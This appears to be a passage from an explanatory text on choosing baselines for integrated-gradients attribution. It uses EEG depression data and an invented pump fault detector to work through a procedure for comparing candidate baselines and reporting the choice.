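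The two simplest baselines, zeros and random noise, both have problems because of how the data was prepared. Preprocessing rescaled each electrode's signal to average zero, so an input of zeros is a flat line at all 19 electrodes. In a real patient, that would suggest a disconnected machine or a brain without activity. Preprocessing also filtered out frequencies above 40 hertz. Independent random values at 200 readings per second spread their energy evenly up to 100 hertz, so about 60% of it would lie in a range that the filter had removed from every training example.

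Averaging the healthy recordings doesn't help, because the peaks in one cancel the troughs in another and the result is again nearly flat. Individual recordings from healthy people are at least realistic inputs, but they have no heartbeat to align them by. The healthy and depressed groups also differ in other ways, such as age. The men with depression in this study were about nine years older on average than the healthy men, so comparing them could pick up signs of age.

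### A procedure, tried on a noisy pump

These cases suggest a series of checks for a new kind of data:

1. List the candidate baselines and write down what each one asserts about the world.
2. Run the model on each candidate and see whether the output makes sense.
3. Check whether each candidate is a possible input, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest training example.
4. Calculate attributions for many inputs with every remaining candidate, and measure how far the rankings change.
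5. Choose according to the question, and report the choice.

A hypothetical detector of faults in factory pumps shows how this works. All its numbers are invented. A microphone measures the loudness of three kinds of sound, hum, whine and hiss, in decibels. The detector calculates

F = 0.1 × (hum + whine + hiss) − 17

and raises an alarm above 1. All the training recordings score between −3 and 3. One pump has levels of 82, 62 and 45, so its score is 1.9, and the mechanic wants to know why the alarm went off.

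A user who fills in zeros might think that they stand for silence. On the usual scale for sound in air, 0 decibels is roughly the faintest sound that a person can hear, and true silence would be minus infinity. In digital recording, 0 decibels often means the loudest sound that the equipment can store, so an input of zeros could even represent a deafening machine. This detector uses the scale for sound in air. The user lists four candidates:

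| Baseline | What it asserts | Hum, whine, hiss | Output | Distance from nearest training recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A barely audible factory | 0, 0, 0 | −17 | 85 |
| Pump switched off | The factory without this pump | 55, 45, 42 | −2.8 | 12 |
| Average of all recordings | A typical pump, at a typical speed | 74, 53, 42 | −0.1 | 4 |
| Same pump, healthy, at the same speed | This pump without the fault | 80, 50, 40 | 0 | 0 |

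The zeros fail both checks. Their output is far outside the range of real scores, and no recording comes close to them. The recording of the switched-off pump is a real sound, but the detector learned only from running pumps, so its output for that recording is less trustworthy. The average passes both checks, but someone who works with sound would notice that averaging decibels is different from averaging energy. Decibels are logarithmic, so the average of 60 and 80 decibels is 70, while the average energy of the two sounds corresponds to about 77.

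Because the detector is linear, the IG score of each sound is 0.1 times its difference from the baseline:

| Baseline | Hum | Whine | Hiss | Sum | Pairs in a different order from the last row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 8.2 | 6.2 | 4.5 | 18.9 | 2 of 3 |
| Pump switched off | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 4.7 | 2 of 3 |
| Average of all recordings | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Same pump, healthy | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.9 | 0 of 3 |

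With a baseline of zeros, the scores follow how loud each sound is, so the pump's normal hum ranks first. When the healthy pump is the baseline, the hum ranks last and the whine accounts for most of the alarm.

The last column counts the pairs of features whose order differs between two rankings. Ibrahim and colleagues use a weighted version, in which swapping two important features counts more than swapping two minor ones. If the average count over a few hundred recordings were close to zero, the choice among these candidates would hardly affect which sounds appear to matter most. Two baselines can agree and still both be wrong. The zeros and the silent pump rank the sounds identically here, and neither ranking would help the mechanic.

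A report should contain enough for a reader to repeat the calculation and to recognise which question it addresses. For the pump, it would include:

- the baseline's values, in the units that the model receives, and any rescaling of the data
- what the baseline represents, here the same pump at the same speed after an inspection found no fault
- the outputs on the input and on the baseline
- the other candidates, the reason for rejecting each, and how far the rankings changed
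- whether the user chose the baseline before or after seeing the attributions
- the replacement value in any ablation test
- for a baseline distribution, where the examples came from and how many there were

### Where the procedure needs an expert

The checks ruled out the zeros and cast doubt on the silent pump. They don't distinguish between the average recording and the healthy pump, because both are realistic and have sensible outputs. The healthy pump is better here because the mechanic wants to find a fault. An engineer who wants to know how this pump differs from the factory's other pumps might prefer the average.

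Drawing up the list of candidate baselines also required expertise. Somebody had to know that a pump hums louder at higher speed, so the two recordings needed to match in speed, and somebody had to inspect the pump before calling it healthy. The procedure compares only the candidates it is given, so if all of them are poor, it will select a poor one.

The need to choose a baseline limits the use of attribution for discovery, because the user decides in advance which differences to ignore, and those differences get little or no credit. By matching the speed, the user removed most of the hum's score. If the pump broke because someone had been running it too fast, these attributions would be a poor way to find the cause. An expert in a well-understood field can say which differences are safe to ignore, but in a new field the user may unknowingly ignore the important one.

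Attributions can still suggest where to look. The whine ranks first or second with all four baselines, so it is a reasonable lead, and the mechanic can check it by opening the pump and examining the bearing. Psychiatrists can't check a lead this way because there is no laboratory test for depression. If attributions highlighted a pattern in the EEG, researchers would have to look for it in new patients, using a method that doesn't depend on the baseline.
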